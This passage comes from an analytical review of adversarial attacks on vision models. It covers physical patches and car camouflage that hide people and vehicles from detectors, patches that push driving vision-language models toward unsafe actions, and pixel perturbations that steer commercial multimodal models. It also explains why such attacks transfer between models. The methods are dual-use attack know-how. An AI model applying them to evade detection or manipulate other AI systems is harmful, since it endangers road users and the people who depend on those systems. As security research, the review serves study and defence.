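Their finding about weather also depends on the measure. Adding simulated rain, snow and fog to the optimisation made the patches less effective at lowering scores but more effective at lowering AP. Their stated conclusion, that preparing for bad weather doesn't help the attacker, reflects only the first result.

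### What the computation adds

According to Shrestha and colleagues, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *PADetBench* that nobody can hold outdoor conditions steady, so published comparisons of physical attacks are rarely fair. They used a simulator instead, running more than 8,000 tests that covered 23 attacks and 48 detectors under the same conditions. A simulator makes it fair to compare attacks with one another, but it can't show how much effectiveness they lose outdoors, because it leaves out some of the causes of that loss. On the Peugeot, the simulated increase in the miss rate was more than twice the real one for YOLOv5 and 20 times the real one for RT-DETR.

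The gain from computing a pattern depends mainly on how much the attacker knows in advance. It is large when the attacker knows the detector, the viewing height and the street. In the Adelaide images, computed roof patches cut the score by 71% and random ones by 29%, and the printed versions did about as well as the digital ones. In simulation, a single decal for all vehicles and heights gained at most 2.6 points over an ordinary marking against the four detectors. For a whole car at street level, the Peugeot results suggest a gain of between 0 and 13 points against YOLOv5, and probably less against newer detectors unless the pattern is made for them. Clothing is the exception, since Wang's printed outfits did far better than ordinary camouflage when people wore them.

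A trial to settle the question for vehicles would need three cars of the same model. One would keep its original paint, the second would have a pattern computed for that model of car and a specific detector, and the third would have a wrap with the same colours and shapes arranged at random. The experimenters would photograph all three within the same hour, which avoids the week's delay that weakened the Peugeot test. They would use the same marked positions for each car, at several distances and heights, then swap the cars' places and repeat. They would run the photographs through that detector and several others. A fourth car in plain grey would be worth adding, given how well the grey square did.

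The trial would also have to be large. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 370 independent photographs of each car to distinguish a miss rate of 17% from one of 10%, and about 1,500 to distinguish 5% from 3%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that around 100 pairs would be enough to distinguish a rate of 12.1% from zero, but that would show only that a decal has some effect. If the random wrap hid the car as often as the computed one, those who say that ordinary paint is enough would be right about vehicles. If the computed wrap hid it much more often, and from most positions, the sceptics would have to explain why the loss on the Peugeot was not simply due to putting one car's pattern on another.

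## How well attacks carry over to other models

The Peugeot's pattern was also at a disadvantage because it was developed using YOLOv3, which was not among the six detectors tested. All the results therefore depended on transfer.

Researchers usually report transfer in a table with a row for each model they computed a pattern on and a column for each model they tested. For example, the entry in the YOLOv5 row and the YOLOv2 column is the success rate of a YOLOv5 pattern against YOLOv2. The diagonal entries are the white-box case, where each pattern is tested on the model it was computed on. Each row shows how widely one pattern works, and each column shows how vulnerable one model is. A low figure off the diagonal may mean that the pattern transfers poorly or that the tested model resists every pattern, including one made for it. The table also needs a control pattern of the same size.

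### Clothing for surveillance cameras

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, computed clothing patterns that hide pedestrians from cameras mounted several metres up. Their optimiser works on short sequences of video and tries to produce long, unbroken runs of misses. With *oₜ* for the detector's score in frame *t* and *τ* for the threshold, it minimises

1 − Σ *wₜSₜ* / Σ *wₜ*, where *Sₜ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*τ* − *oₜ*)))

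*Sₜ* is close to 1 when the score is well below the threshold and close to 0 when it is well above. The weight *wₜ* grows with the number of misses just before frame *t*, so a detection that ends a long run of misses carries a larger penalty than an isolated one.

The group computed patterns on five detectors and tested each pattern on the other detectors. An attempt succeeds if the detector misses the person, gives a wrong label, gives a score of 0.5 or less, or draws a box that overlaps the person too little.

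| Pattern computed on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN | 3.81% to 29.90% |
| YOLO models | Deformable DETR | 16.19% to 61.90% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO models | 74.10% to 74.67% |

Patterns made to fool Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, also worked on YOLO models about three-quarters of the time. YOLO patterns did much worse against Deformable DETR, so transfer in one direction is a poor guide to transfer in the other. The YOLO patterns were weakest against Faster R-CNN, where the lowest success rate, 3.81%, was no better than that of plain clothing in another of the group's tests.

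That other test compared AdvSerial with seven earlier patterns, all computed on YOLOv2:

| Clothing | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| White, grey or random noise | 13.3% to 17.0% | 5.5% to 6.3% |
| Seven earlier patterns | 40.0% to 69.1% | 20.4% to 30.3% |
| AdvSerial | 89.7% | 79.2% |

The two tables conflict: no YOLO pattern in the first succeeds more than 29.90% of the time on Faster R-CNN, but a YOLOv2 pattern made by the same method reaches 79.2% in the second. Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference or say which images the first table covers. Both tables probably use the same number of images, since their percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 525. The earlier patterns, at 20% to 30%, are consistent with the first table. Until someone repeats the test, 79.2% is better treated as an outlier than as evidence that YOLO patterns transfer well to Faster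 R-CNN.

YOLOv2 dates from 2017, so the group also tried its YOLOv2 pattern, AdvSerial, on the smallest versions of three newer models. YOLOv8 missed 36% of the people and YOLOv10 missed 33%, but YOLOv12 missed only 7.6%, so an attack won't necessarily transfer well even within the YOLO family. The test included no plain clothing for comparison, but YOLOv8 missed only 1.7% of people wearing one of the earlier patterns, so covering the body can't account for the 36%. A rival pattern, AdvReal, did about as well as AdvSerial on YOLOv12, with 7.4% missed.

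The group also had the clothes made and filmed people wearing them. YOLOv5 failed to detect the wearer in 392 of 525 photographs, or about 75%. It detected people in ordinary clothes almost every time, and the pattern was least effective when the wearer walked or swung their arms. The result on real people is strong, but the group had computed the pattern on YOLOv5 itself, so it doesn't measure transfer to other models.

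### Two stronger claims

Two groups that share several members report much better transfer. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a patch called TriPatch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. They train it to lower confidence scores, shift bounding boxes away from the person and make overlapping boxes eliminate one another during non-maximum suppression. They computed patches on eight detectors and tested them on all eight. The next table gives some of their results on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. The figures are AP in per cent, and a lower AP means a stronger attack.

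| Patch computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.89 | 4.99 | 12.35 | 44.25 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.29 | 6.19 | 19.85 | 32.21 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.34 | 8.94 | 7.42 | 34.92 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.15 | 10.21 | 20.67 | 28.40 |

The rows and columns here follow the paper's text, but the headings in the paper's table label them the other way round. The labelling determines whether a YOLOv2 patch leaves Faster R-CNN with an AP of 44.25% or 1.15%. The text is almost certainly right, because under the table's headings six of the seven YOLO patches would fool Faster R-CNN better than a patch computed on Faster R-CNN itself. The paper's comparison with older methods also shows YOLOv2 as one of the easiest detectors to fool and Faster R-CNN as one of the hardest.

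On this reading, TriPatch's results partly match AdvSerial's, since Faster R-CNN again resists YOLO patches better than most YOLO models do. But Faster R-CNN also resists the patch made to attack it. That patch lowers its AP by 71.6 points and the YOLOv5 patch lowers it by 67.8, so transfer reduces the attack's effect by only about 5%.

The success measure explains some of the disagreement with AdvSerial. Yan and colleagues count whatever the detector reports without a patch as correct, which sets the starting AP at 100%. AP may then fall because of false alarms or lower scores as well as missed people, as Hartnett's tests on stored images showed.

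The TriPatch test also lacks a plain patch for comparison. If a plain square alone had lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 50 points, the computed design would account for 21.6 points of the drop from the Faster R-CNN patch and 5.8 points of the drop from the YOLOv2 patch. The share of the effect that carries over from YOLOv2 would then fall from 78% to 27%. The group printed its patch and tested it at distances of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, but didn't compare detectors in that test.

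Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, include plain patches. They computed their patch, AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together and tested it on YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD. In this test, only the SSD result measures transfer to an unseen model. They also tried the other two pairs, so each detector was left out once. The table shows AP on COCO, in per cent.

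| Detector tested | White patch | Patch computed on the other two | Patch computed on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 53.75 | 28.15 | 22.91 |
| Faster R-CNN | 45.61 | 33.87 | 29.40 |
| SSD | 52.07 | 32.08 | 30.65 |

A patch computed on YOLOv5 and SSD lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by 11.7 points more than a white patch did. When Faster R-CNN was also used to design the patch, the difference was 16.2 points, so the attack kept 72% of its extra effect without access to the target. The corresponding shares for YOLOv5 and SSD are 83% and 93%. Because it includes the white-patch control, this is the best evidence here that a patch can work on a detector that wasn't used to design it.

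The attackers had two models to work from, which helps an attack carry over to others. An older method, AdvPatch, used YOLOv5 alone. Compared with a white patch, it lowered AP by 28.5 points on YOLOv5 but by only 12.0 on Faster R-CNN and 14.6 on SSD, so it kept about half its effect or less on those models.

Differences in measures, controls and the number of source models therefore explain much of the gap between AdvSerial's low figures and the stronger claims. They don't explain AdvSerial's own two figures for Faster R-CNN. All of AdvAD's figures come from patches pasted onto the centre of each object in stored photographs. Zhu and colleagues show photographs of printed patches working but give no success rate for them.

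### Driving models that answer in words

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes a camera image and describes in words what the car should do. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested three such models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. They put one patch on a bus shelter beside a crosswalk to try to make the model recommend driving on while a pedestrian crossed. They put another on a motorway billboard to try to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier.

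The program adjusted the patch without using the models' gradients. At each of 150 steps, it tried 20 random changes, each in both directions, and moved the patch towards the versions that brought the model's answer closer to the chosen sentence. For the crosswalk, the table gives the share of frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action.

| Patch computed on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
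|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The motorway results were similar, with transferred patches succeeding in 61.7% to 74.3% of frames. The group's headline figure of 73% to 91% is the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the original one. For the Dolphins patch on OmniDrive, this ratio is 58.3 / 76.0 = 0.77. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, it is 72.1 / 71.7 = 1.01, so the patch worked slightly better on the new model. The paper gives 0.85 because it divides by OmniDrive's 84.4% in this one case, and the motorway table contains the same error.

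These figures suggest that a chosen error carries over well to other models, but Fernandez and colleagues don't report how often each model recommended something unsafe without a patch, although they recorded those runs. They also didn't test an ordinary advertisement in the same place. If a model recommends driving on in 40% of frames without any patch, a success rate of 60% is much weaker evidence of transfer than it seems.

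The sample was also small. Each figure comes from five simulated drives of 8 to 12 frames, or about 50 frames in all. The gap between 58.3% and 62.1% is about two frames, so there is little evidence for the group's ranking of the three models by vulnerability. A driving model also has only a few possible actions, so an attacker can cause a chosen error more easily than in a free description of a picture.

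### Faint changes to uploaded pictures

General-purpose vision-language models such as GPT and Claude are harder targets in one respect, because their makers keep the weights secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes the usual way round this, which is to use a public model such as CLIP as the surrogate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, developed this approach into a method called M-Attack. The attacker picks a second picture, *t*, and alters the first, *x*, so that CLIP converts both into similar lists of numbers:

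maximise the average over several CLIP models *f* of cos( *f*(crop of *x* + *δ*), *f*(crop of *t*) ), subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. At every step, the program randomly crops each picture, keeping between half and all of it. When the group compared whole pictures instead, the match on the CLIP models was closer, but the attack transferred worst.

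The target model describes both the altered picture and *t*, and a language model rates how similar the two descriptions are. An attempt succeeds if the rating is above 0.3. Under a stricter test, the description of the altered picture must contain every keyword that people had assigned to *t*, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake".

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, repeated the attack on newer models and added an improved version, M-Attack-V2, which averages the gradient over ten crops at each iteration. Both groups used 100 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16 brightness steps. Each cell in the table gives the success rate, followed by the share of attempts that matched every keyword.

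| Model tested | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% / 13% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% / 15% | – |
| o1 | 94% / 20% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% / 11% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% / 3% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% / 3% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% / 10% | 60% / 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% / 6% | 61% / 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% / 30% | 97% / 48% |

M-Attack was far less successful on the newer OpenAI models than on GPT-4o, but far more successful on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude 3.5. The two groups used different language models as judges, but a stricter or more lenient judge should have shifted both companies' results in the same direction. A company's newer models are therefore not reliably harder to fool than its older ones. The 94% success rate against o1 suggests that models that reason at length before answering are no safer. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time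 on o1's successor, o3, which sometimes detected that a picture looked odd but still gave the answer the attacker wanted.

The exact rates are uncertain. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 50% and 69%. Zhao and colleagues report 60% for GPT-6 Astra in one table and 68% in another. They also note that providers keep updating their models, so the rates may change.

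A smaller budget makes attacks much less effective. With a budget of 16 brightness steps, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and 29% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those rates fell to 82% and 5% with 8 steps, and to 26% and 1% with 4. Zhao and colleagues found that, with a budget of 4, every attack they tried was weak against the two GPT-6 models.

In all of these tests, the attacker sent the altered file straight to the model, so every pixel arrived as computed. An attacker who alters a physical object can't control the pixels that precisely. Printing and scanning alone shifted the pixels of Sharif's pattern by more, on average, than the maximum change M-Attack allowed. The results matter for a service that screens uploaded pictures, but they don't show that anyone could print such a change on a car or a coat and fool GPT-6 Astra through a camera.

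### Any error or a chosen one

M-Attack's success rates count only answers that resemble the attacker's chosen picture, so they leave out other damage. Li and colleagues found that when three older methods failed by this standard, Gemini 2.0 still gave a vague answer in 45% to 76% of cases, for example by calling the picture blurry or abstract. The share was 6% to 21% for GPT-4o and 11% to 29% for Claude 3.5. An attacker who only wants to spoil the answer would therefore do better than the success rates suggest. However, the rates don't record whether the model also mentioned what was really in the picture, and someone trying to hide a car needs the description to leave it out.

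Attacks carry over less often when the criterion for success is stricter. M-Attack-V2 brought GPT-6 Astra's description close to that of the chosen picture in 60% of attempts, but only 20% of the descriptions contained every keyword. Tests on detectors, such as AdvSerial's, usually count any failure to find the person as a success, so their rates cannot be compared with success rates for producing a chosen description.

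The results indicate that attacks on detectors carry over to other models only partly and unevenly. A pattern usually keeps some effect on a model that wasn't used to make it, and often a large effect on a closely related one. Patterns computed on a single YOLO model lose much more of their effect on Faster R-CNN, but computing them on two different detectors recovers part of the loss. The outdoor tests also showed uneven transfer. Eykholt's YOLOv2 poster worked less often on Faster R-CNN, and the Peugeot's pattern had a clear effect only on YOLOv5. Someone who puts up a single pattern against cars with unknown detectors can expect it to affect some of them, but can't tell which without testing it on those detectors.

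## Why attacks carry over between some models and not others

An attacker who knew why attacks transfer between models could predict which detectors an attack will fool without testing it on each one. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The first is that models learn the same faint patterns from their training images, in which case an attack should transfer between any two models that have learned the same patterns, however different their designs. The second is geometric, and under it transfer should depend on how closely the models' gradients agree and how near their boundaries between labels lie to each other. The third is that transfer comes from shared training data, a shared architecture or a common reliance on texture, in which case attacks should transfer well within a family of models and poorly outside it.

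### Faint patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a classifier uses any pattern that helps it predict the label, including patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is also robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst change that the budget allows:

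average over images of [ min over allowed *δ* of *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ] > 0

Suppose a measure of ear shape is about +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a faint pattern in the fur averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. An attacker who can shift either by 0.3 can reverse the fur pattern but not the ear shape. Ordinary training favours both features because both help distinguish cats from dogs. Two models that have learned the fur pattern will both fail when an attacker reverses it.

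The group tested this idea by training a network on images that look mislabelled to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They gave every training image a new label, either at random or by a fixed rule that always replaces one class with the same wrong class.
3. They computed a small perturbation that made the classifier give the new label, and stored the altered image under that label.
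4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

The table shows the new network's accuracy in the final test.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. A network that learned only what people can see should do no better than that with random labels, and even worse with the fixed rule, because the visible content of each training image is paired with the wrong label. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify normal images.

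Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objects that the perturbations may also carry faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh estimates that these traces can account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version. The objection is weaker against the fixed-rule result, where the original visible features would lead the network to the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the use of the word "useful" and proposes applying it only to features that also help models that learn in other ways.

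To connect the result with transfer, Ilyas's group trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had altered to fool a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. The explanation predicts this pattern, though five designs are a small sample.

### Attacks built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that adversarial examples don't have to contain shared features. The method attacks one network while protecting ten others. With *f* for the network under attack, *fᵢ* for the others, *t* for the chosen wrong label and *y* for the right one, each step is

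*x* ← Π( *x* − *α* · [ ∇ₓ*L*(*f*, *x*, *t*) + average over *i* of ∇ₓ*L*(*fᵢ*, *x*, *y*) ] )

The first gradient pushes *f* towards the wrong label, and the average keeps the ten other networks on the right one. All eleven were ResNet18 networks that Nakkiran had trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. Nakkiran tested the attacks on another newly trained ResNet18 and counted an attack as transferring only if that network gave the same wrong label. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of image.

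| Attack | Success on the network under attack | Success on a new network | Accuracy on normal images after training on the altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8 brightness steps per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Built not to transfer, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, total length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Built not to transfer, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

A new network trained on the attacks that did not transfer learned almost nothing that helped it classify normal images correctly. Its accuracy on them was 2.5%, which is below chance because it had learned to associate the visible content of its training images with the wrong labels. It gave those wrong labels 75.9% of the time.

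Nakkiran concludes that an attacker can exploit either shared features or the quirks of one network, and that standard PGD finds the shared features. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that the quirks exist and welcome the result because it strengthens the link between transfer and learnable features. They are right about the link, but the method deliberately removes whatever the ten protected networks respond to, and the new network was of the same kind as those ten. The experiment therefore explains why some attacks fail to transfer, but not why a normal attack transfers to one design and not another.

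### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer a formula for comparing two models. They use the same linear approximation as FGSM, but limit the total length of the perturbation to *ε*. Let *ĝ* be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the image and *g* the gradient of the target's loss. The attacker knows only *ĝ*, so the best available perturbation is *δ* = *ε* · *ĝ* / ‖*ĝ*‖. It raises the target's loss by

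Δ*ℓ* = *δ* · *g* = *ε* · ‖*g*‖ · *R*, where *R* = (*ĝ* · *g*) / (‖*ĝ*‖ · ‖*g*‖)

*R* is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With white-box access, the attacker could raise the loss by *ε* · ‖*g*‖, so *R* is the fraction of that increase that carries over. If the gradients are at right angles, nothing carries over, and if *R* is negative, the attack makes the target more likely to classify the input correctly.

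A two-pixel image and three invented linear models can show why an attack carries over to some models and not others. Each model gives the image a score of 2 for "car" and labels it "car" as long as the score is above zero. Brightening the first pixel by one step adds 0.4 to model A's score, 0.4 to B's and 0.3 to C's. Brightening the second pixel by one step adds 0.3 to A's score and 0.4 to C's, but lowers B's by 0.3. The attacker may make a change with a total length of 10 steps.

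| Change | Score from A | Score from B | Score from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darken the first pixel by 8 and the second by 6 | −3.0 | 0.6 | −2.8 |
| Darken the first pixel by 10 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Darken the second pixel by 10 | −1.0 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

All three changes fool A. The change in the first row is the strongest possible attack on A, and it also fools C, whose gradient is closely aligned with A's (*R* = 0.96). It fails on B, where *R* is only 0.28 and the score falls by 1.4 instead of 5. The second change is weaker against A but fools all three models because it relies on the pixel that they all weight the same way. The third makes B more confident that the image shows a car.

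The length of the target's gradient matters as well as the angle. If both of B's weights were doubled and its score were still 2, the first change would lower the score by 2.8 and fool B. A model that reacts strongly to small changes is therefore easier to fool with attacks built on any surrogate.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on two-class problems, including telling handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the surrogates and the targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits. Attacks transferred better between better-aligned pairs, and the correlation was statistically significant. Attacks built on surrogates with strong regularisation, a penalty during training that favours smoother models, transferred better on average than attacks built on more complex surrogates of the same type. This held even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training digits. A complex surrogate's loss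 has many accidental peaks that another model lacks, and an attack may stop at one of them.

The formula is less useful for choosing a surrogate in practice, because an attacker who doesn't know the target can't compute *g*. It is also only approximate for deep networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradients of these networks can change greatly along the path of an attack. The formula can't describe random forests, which are made of yes-or-no decision trees and have no gradient. Attacks built on other models still fooled the forests in the digit test. In one tree, the answer depended on whether a pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

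### Boundaries that lie close together

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how far apart two models' decision boundaries are. They moved from a test digit in the direction of an attack until the first model changed its answer, then checked how much nearer or farther the second model's boundary was. For two neural networks, the first boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the gap between the two boundaries was only 0.32. An attack that barely crosses the first boundary may therefore stop short of the second, but one of length 2 would usually cross both, and the attacks in the paper had a length of 5. This explains why attackers who want transfer aim for a confident wrong answer rather than the smallest possible change.

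The group also counted how many independent directions an attack could take. In an image with many pixels, up to 1/*α*² directions can be at right angles to one another while each has a cosine of at least *α* with the gradient. An attacker who needs only a fifth of the gradient's full effect (*α* = 0.2) therefore has up to 25 such directions to choose from, which gives two models more chances to share one.

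| Pair of networks trained on MNIST | Directions that fool the first | Directions that also fool the second |
|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Two convolutional networks | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The convolutional networks, which are closer to modern detectors, shared far fewer directions. Random mixtures of the directions found on the first convolutional network still fooled the second 63% of the time, so a small overlap can be enough for an attack to carry over. But these are small networks that read digits, so the results are weak evidence of how many directions two detectors share.

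Another of the group's attacks used no model. They averaged the 3s and the 7s in MNIST separately, then used the difference between the two averages to shift each digit towards the other class. The accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. Since the shift was computed only from the images, the weakness these models shared must have come from the images too. The shift sometimes left a faint but visible trace of the other digit.

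Attacks don't always transfer between models trained on the same images. Tramèr's group marked two pixels at the centre of each digit, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear model ignores them, but a quadratic model can multiply them and get the label from the sign of the product. Before the change, attacks transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but attacks on one had no effect on the other. Because the models shared training data but had learned different features from it, the experiment separates two of the proposed causes of transfer.

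### Features packed into shared directions

If similar gradients explain transfer, the next thing to explain is why separately trained models have similar gradients. Two recent papers look for the answer in superposition, the way a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer that outputs two numbers can give two features an axis each. If it has to store three, it can place them 120 degrees apart, but activating one then lowers the reading of each of the others by half as much, since cos 120° = −0.5. In general, with *aᵢ* for the strength of feature *i* and *vᵢ* for its direction, the network reads feature *j* as

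*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* · (*vⱼ* · *vᵢ*), summed over all the other features

When features overlap in a network, each active feature slightly changes the readings for the others, and the sum of these changes is called interference. It stays small on normal images, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many. Suppose 100 features each have an overlap with "car" of 0.05, either positive or negative. Shifting each feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the reading for "car" lowers it by 0.5 in total. In a second network with the same features but unrelated signs of overlap, the same shifts would mostly cancel and change the reading by about 0.05.

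Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how attacks transfer between small artificial networks that must compress evidence about many classes into a narrow layer. The transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. In their account, correlations in the training data limit how a network can arrange its features, so networks trained on similar data end up with similar interference between features.

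They also report that PGD found almost exactly the perturbation their theory predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which PGD should find whatever the cause of the weakness. The change in transfer is more informative, though it comes from networks designed to have superposition. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. They also found the predicted structure in attacks on larger image classifiers, though they had added a narrow layer to most of those as well.

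Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, which store up to 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Nobody has a way to change the amount of superposition in a real model, so in ResNet18 they could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure. The experiments measured how vulnerable the models were to attack and did not test whether attacks carry over between models.

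Superposition could explain why models have similar gradients, so it is better treated as part of that explanation than as an alternative to it. It does differ from the account of Ilyas's group, in which the attack adds a pattern that really occurs with the wrong label. Under superposition, the attack can combine features that are unrelated to that label and affect the result only because of how the network stores them.

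### Any wrong label or a chosen one

Attacks transfer less well when the attacker aims for a particular wrong label than when any wrong label will do. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yanpei Liu and colleagues found a large difference between the two on ImageNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), so they computed attacks with a chosen label on several models together.

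Suppose two classifiers both score an image 4 for "car", 3 for "truck" and 0 for "vase", and an attack aimed at "vase" has half as much effect on the second.

| | Car | Truck | Vase | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models before the attack | 4 | 3 | 0 | Car |
| First model after the attack | 1 | 3 | 4 | Vase |
| Second model after the attack | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | Truck |

An attack designed to make one model label a car as a vase may make a second model mislabel the car as something else. The second model makes an error whenever the attack lowers its score for "car" below the score for any other label. For it to answer "vase", the attack must also raise the "vase" score above all the others, so the two models must recognize vases by similar features as well as share weaknesses in recognizing cars.

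Nakkiran's results show that a chosen label doesn't transfer reliably even between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. It transferred in 52.1% of cases when each value could change by at most 8 brightness steps, and in 82.5% when the limit was on the total length of the change. The second rate is probably higher in part because that limit was looser. It allowed a length of 2.5, while changing every value by 8 steps gives a length of at most 1.74. Hiding a car is easier than producing a chosen label, since almost any failure to report the car will do.

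### Designing on several models

In the two-pixel example, averaging the gradients of A and B cancels the component for the second pixel and leaves the component for the first. An attacker who uses both models to design the attack would therefore darken only the first pixel, which also fools C, a model the attacker did not use.

A simplified calculation shows how much an attacker can gain in this way. Suppose each model's gradient has a part of length 1 that all models share and a part of length 2 that belongs to that model alone, with all these parts at right angles. Averaging over *n* models keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest to 2/√*n*. The alignment with a new model is then

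*R* = 1 / √( 5 · (1 + 4/*n*) )

This gives 0.20 for one model, 0.26 for two, 0.32 for four and 0.33 for five, and it never exceeds 0.45. Each added model helps less than the one before. If two models are nearly identical, their private components don't cancel, and the second adds almost nothing.

Varying the input has a similar effect with a single model. The gradient for one crop of a picture includes effects specific to that crop, and averaging over many crops, positions or partly covered versions removes them. The random crops in M-Attack probably helped it transfer for this reason. Averaging the gradient over several nearby versions also smooths it, so the optimiser is less likely to stop at a peak that exists only in the surrogate. Neither technique can remove a quirk that the surrogate shows in every version of the picture, so a second model still helps.

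Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, applied these ideas to car camouflage. They computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of every pair of detectors in a pool and started with the least similar pair. They then repeatedly added the detector whose highest similarity to any detector already chosen was lowest. They ended up with YOLOv3 and ConvNeXt, which are built on convolutional networks, and Swin-T and ViTDet, which are built on transformers.

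Fooling such different detectors often requires opposite changes to the same patch of paint. Simply averaging the detectors' gradients would cancel these changes, so the program divides the texture into squares of 16 by 16 points and adjusts the gradients within each square until they are at right angles and equally long. It then adds them, giving more weight to the detectors that are still hardest to fool. An attempt succeeds if the camouflage brings the detector's confidence below 50%.

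| Version of the camouflage | The four detectors used in the design | Other convolutional detectors | Other transformer detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, simulated | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| Without the loss on internal features | 57.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Without the smoothness penalty | 63.7% | 67.9% | 66.5% |
| Without random masking | 70.0% | 75.9% | 73.4% |
| Full method, 1:18 scale model | 65.7% | 72.8% | 70.6% |

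The pattern did better on average on detectors that the group hadn't used than on those it had, but the two averages cover different detectors. The four that the group used include ConvNeXt, which had largely resisted the group's single-model patterns, so the difference doesn't show that the attack became stronger when transferred.

The loss on internal features flattens the detector's response to the car in its middle layers. Liu and colleagues argue that this improves transfer because different detectors share these responses. But removing the loss weakened the attack by 18.9 points on the four design detectors and by only 13 to 15 on the others, so it made the pattern stronger in general without making it especially transferable. Random masking, which hides parts of the texture during optimisation so that the pattern can't depend on one spot, added 6 to 7 points in every column.

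The choice of detectors is better evidence about transfer. A pattern designed on Faster R-CNN and the similar Cascade R-CNN did far worse on unseen detectors than patterns designed on two dissimilar detectors. Going from two detectors to four steadily improved the results, but adding a fifth, RTMDet, helped very little. The group attributes this to the first four having already covered RTMDet's gradients. That may be right, but the simplified calculation above also gives only a small gain for a fifth model, even if that model is entirely new.

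### Shared data, design and texture

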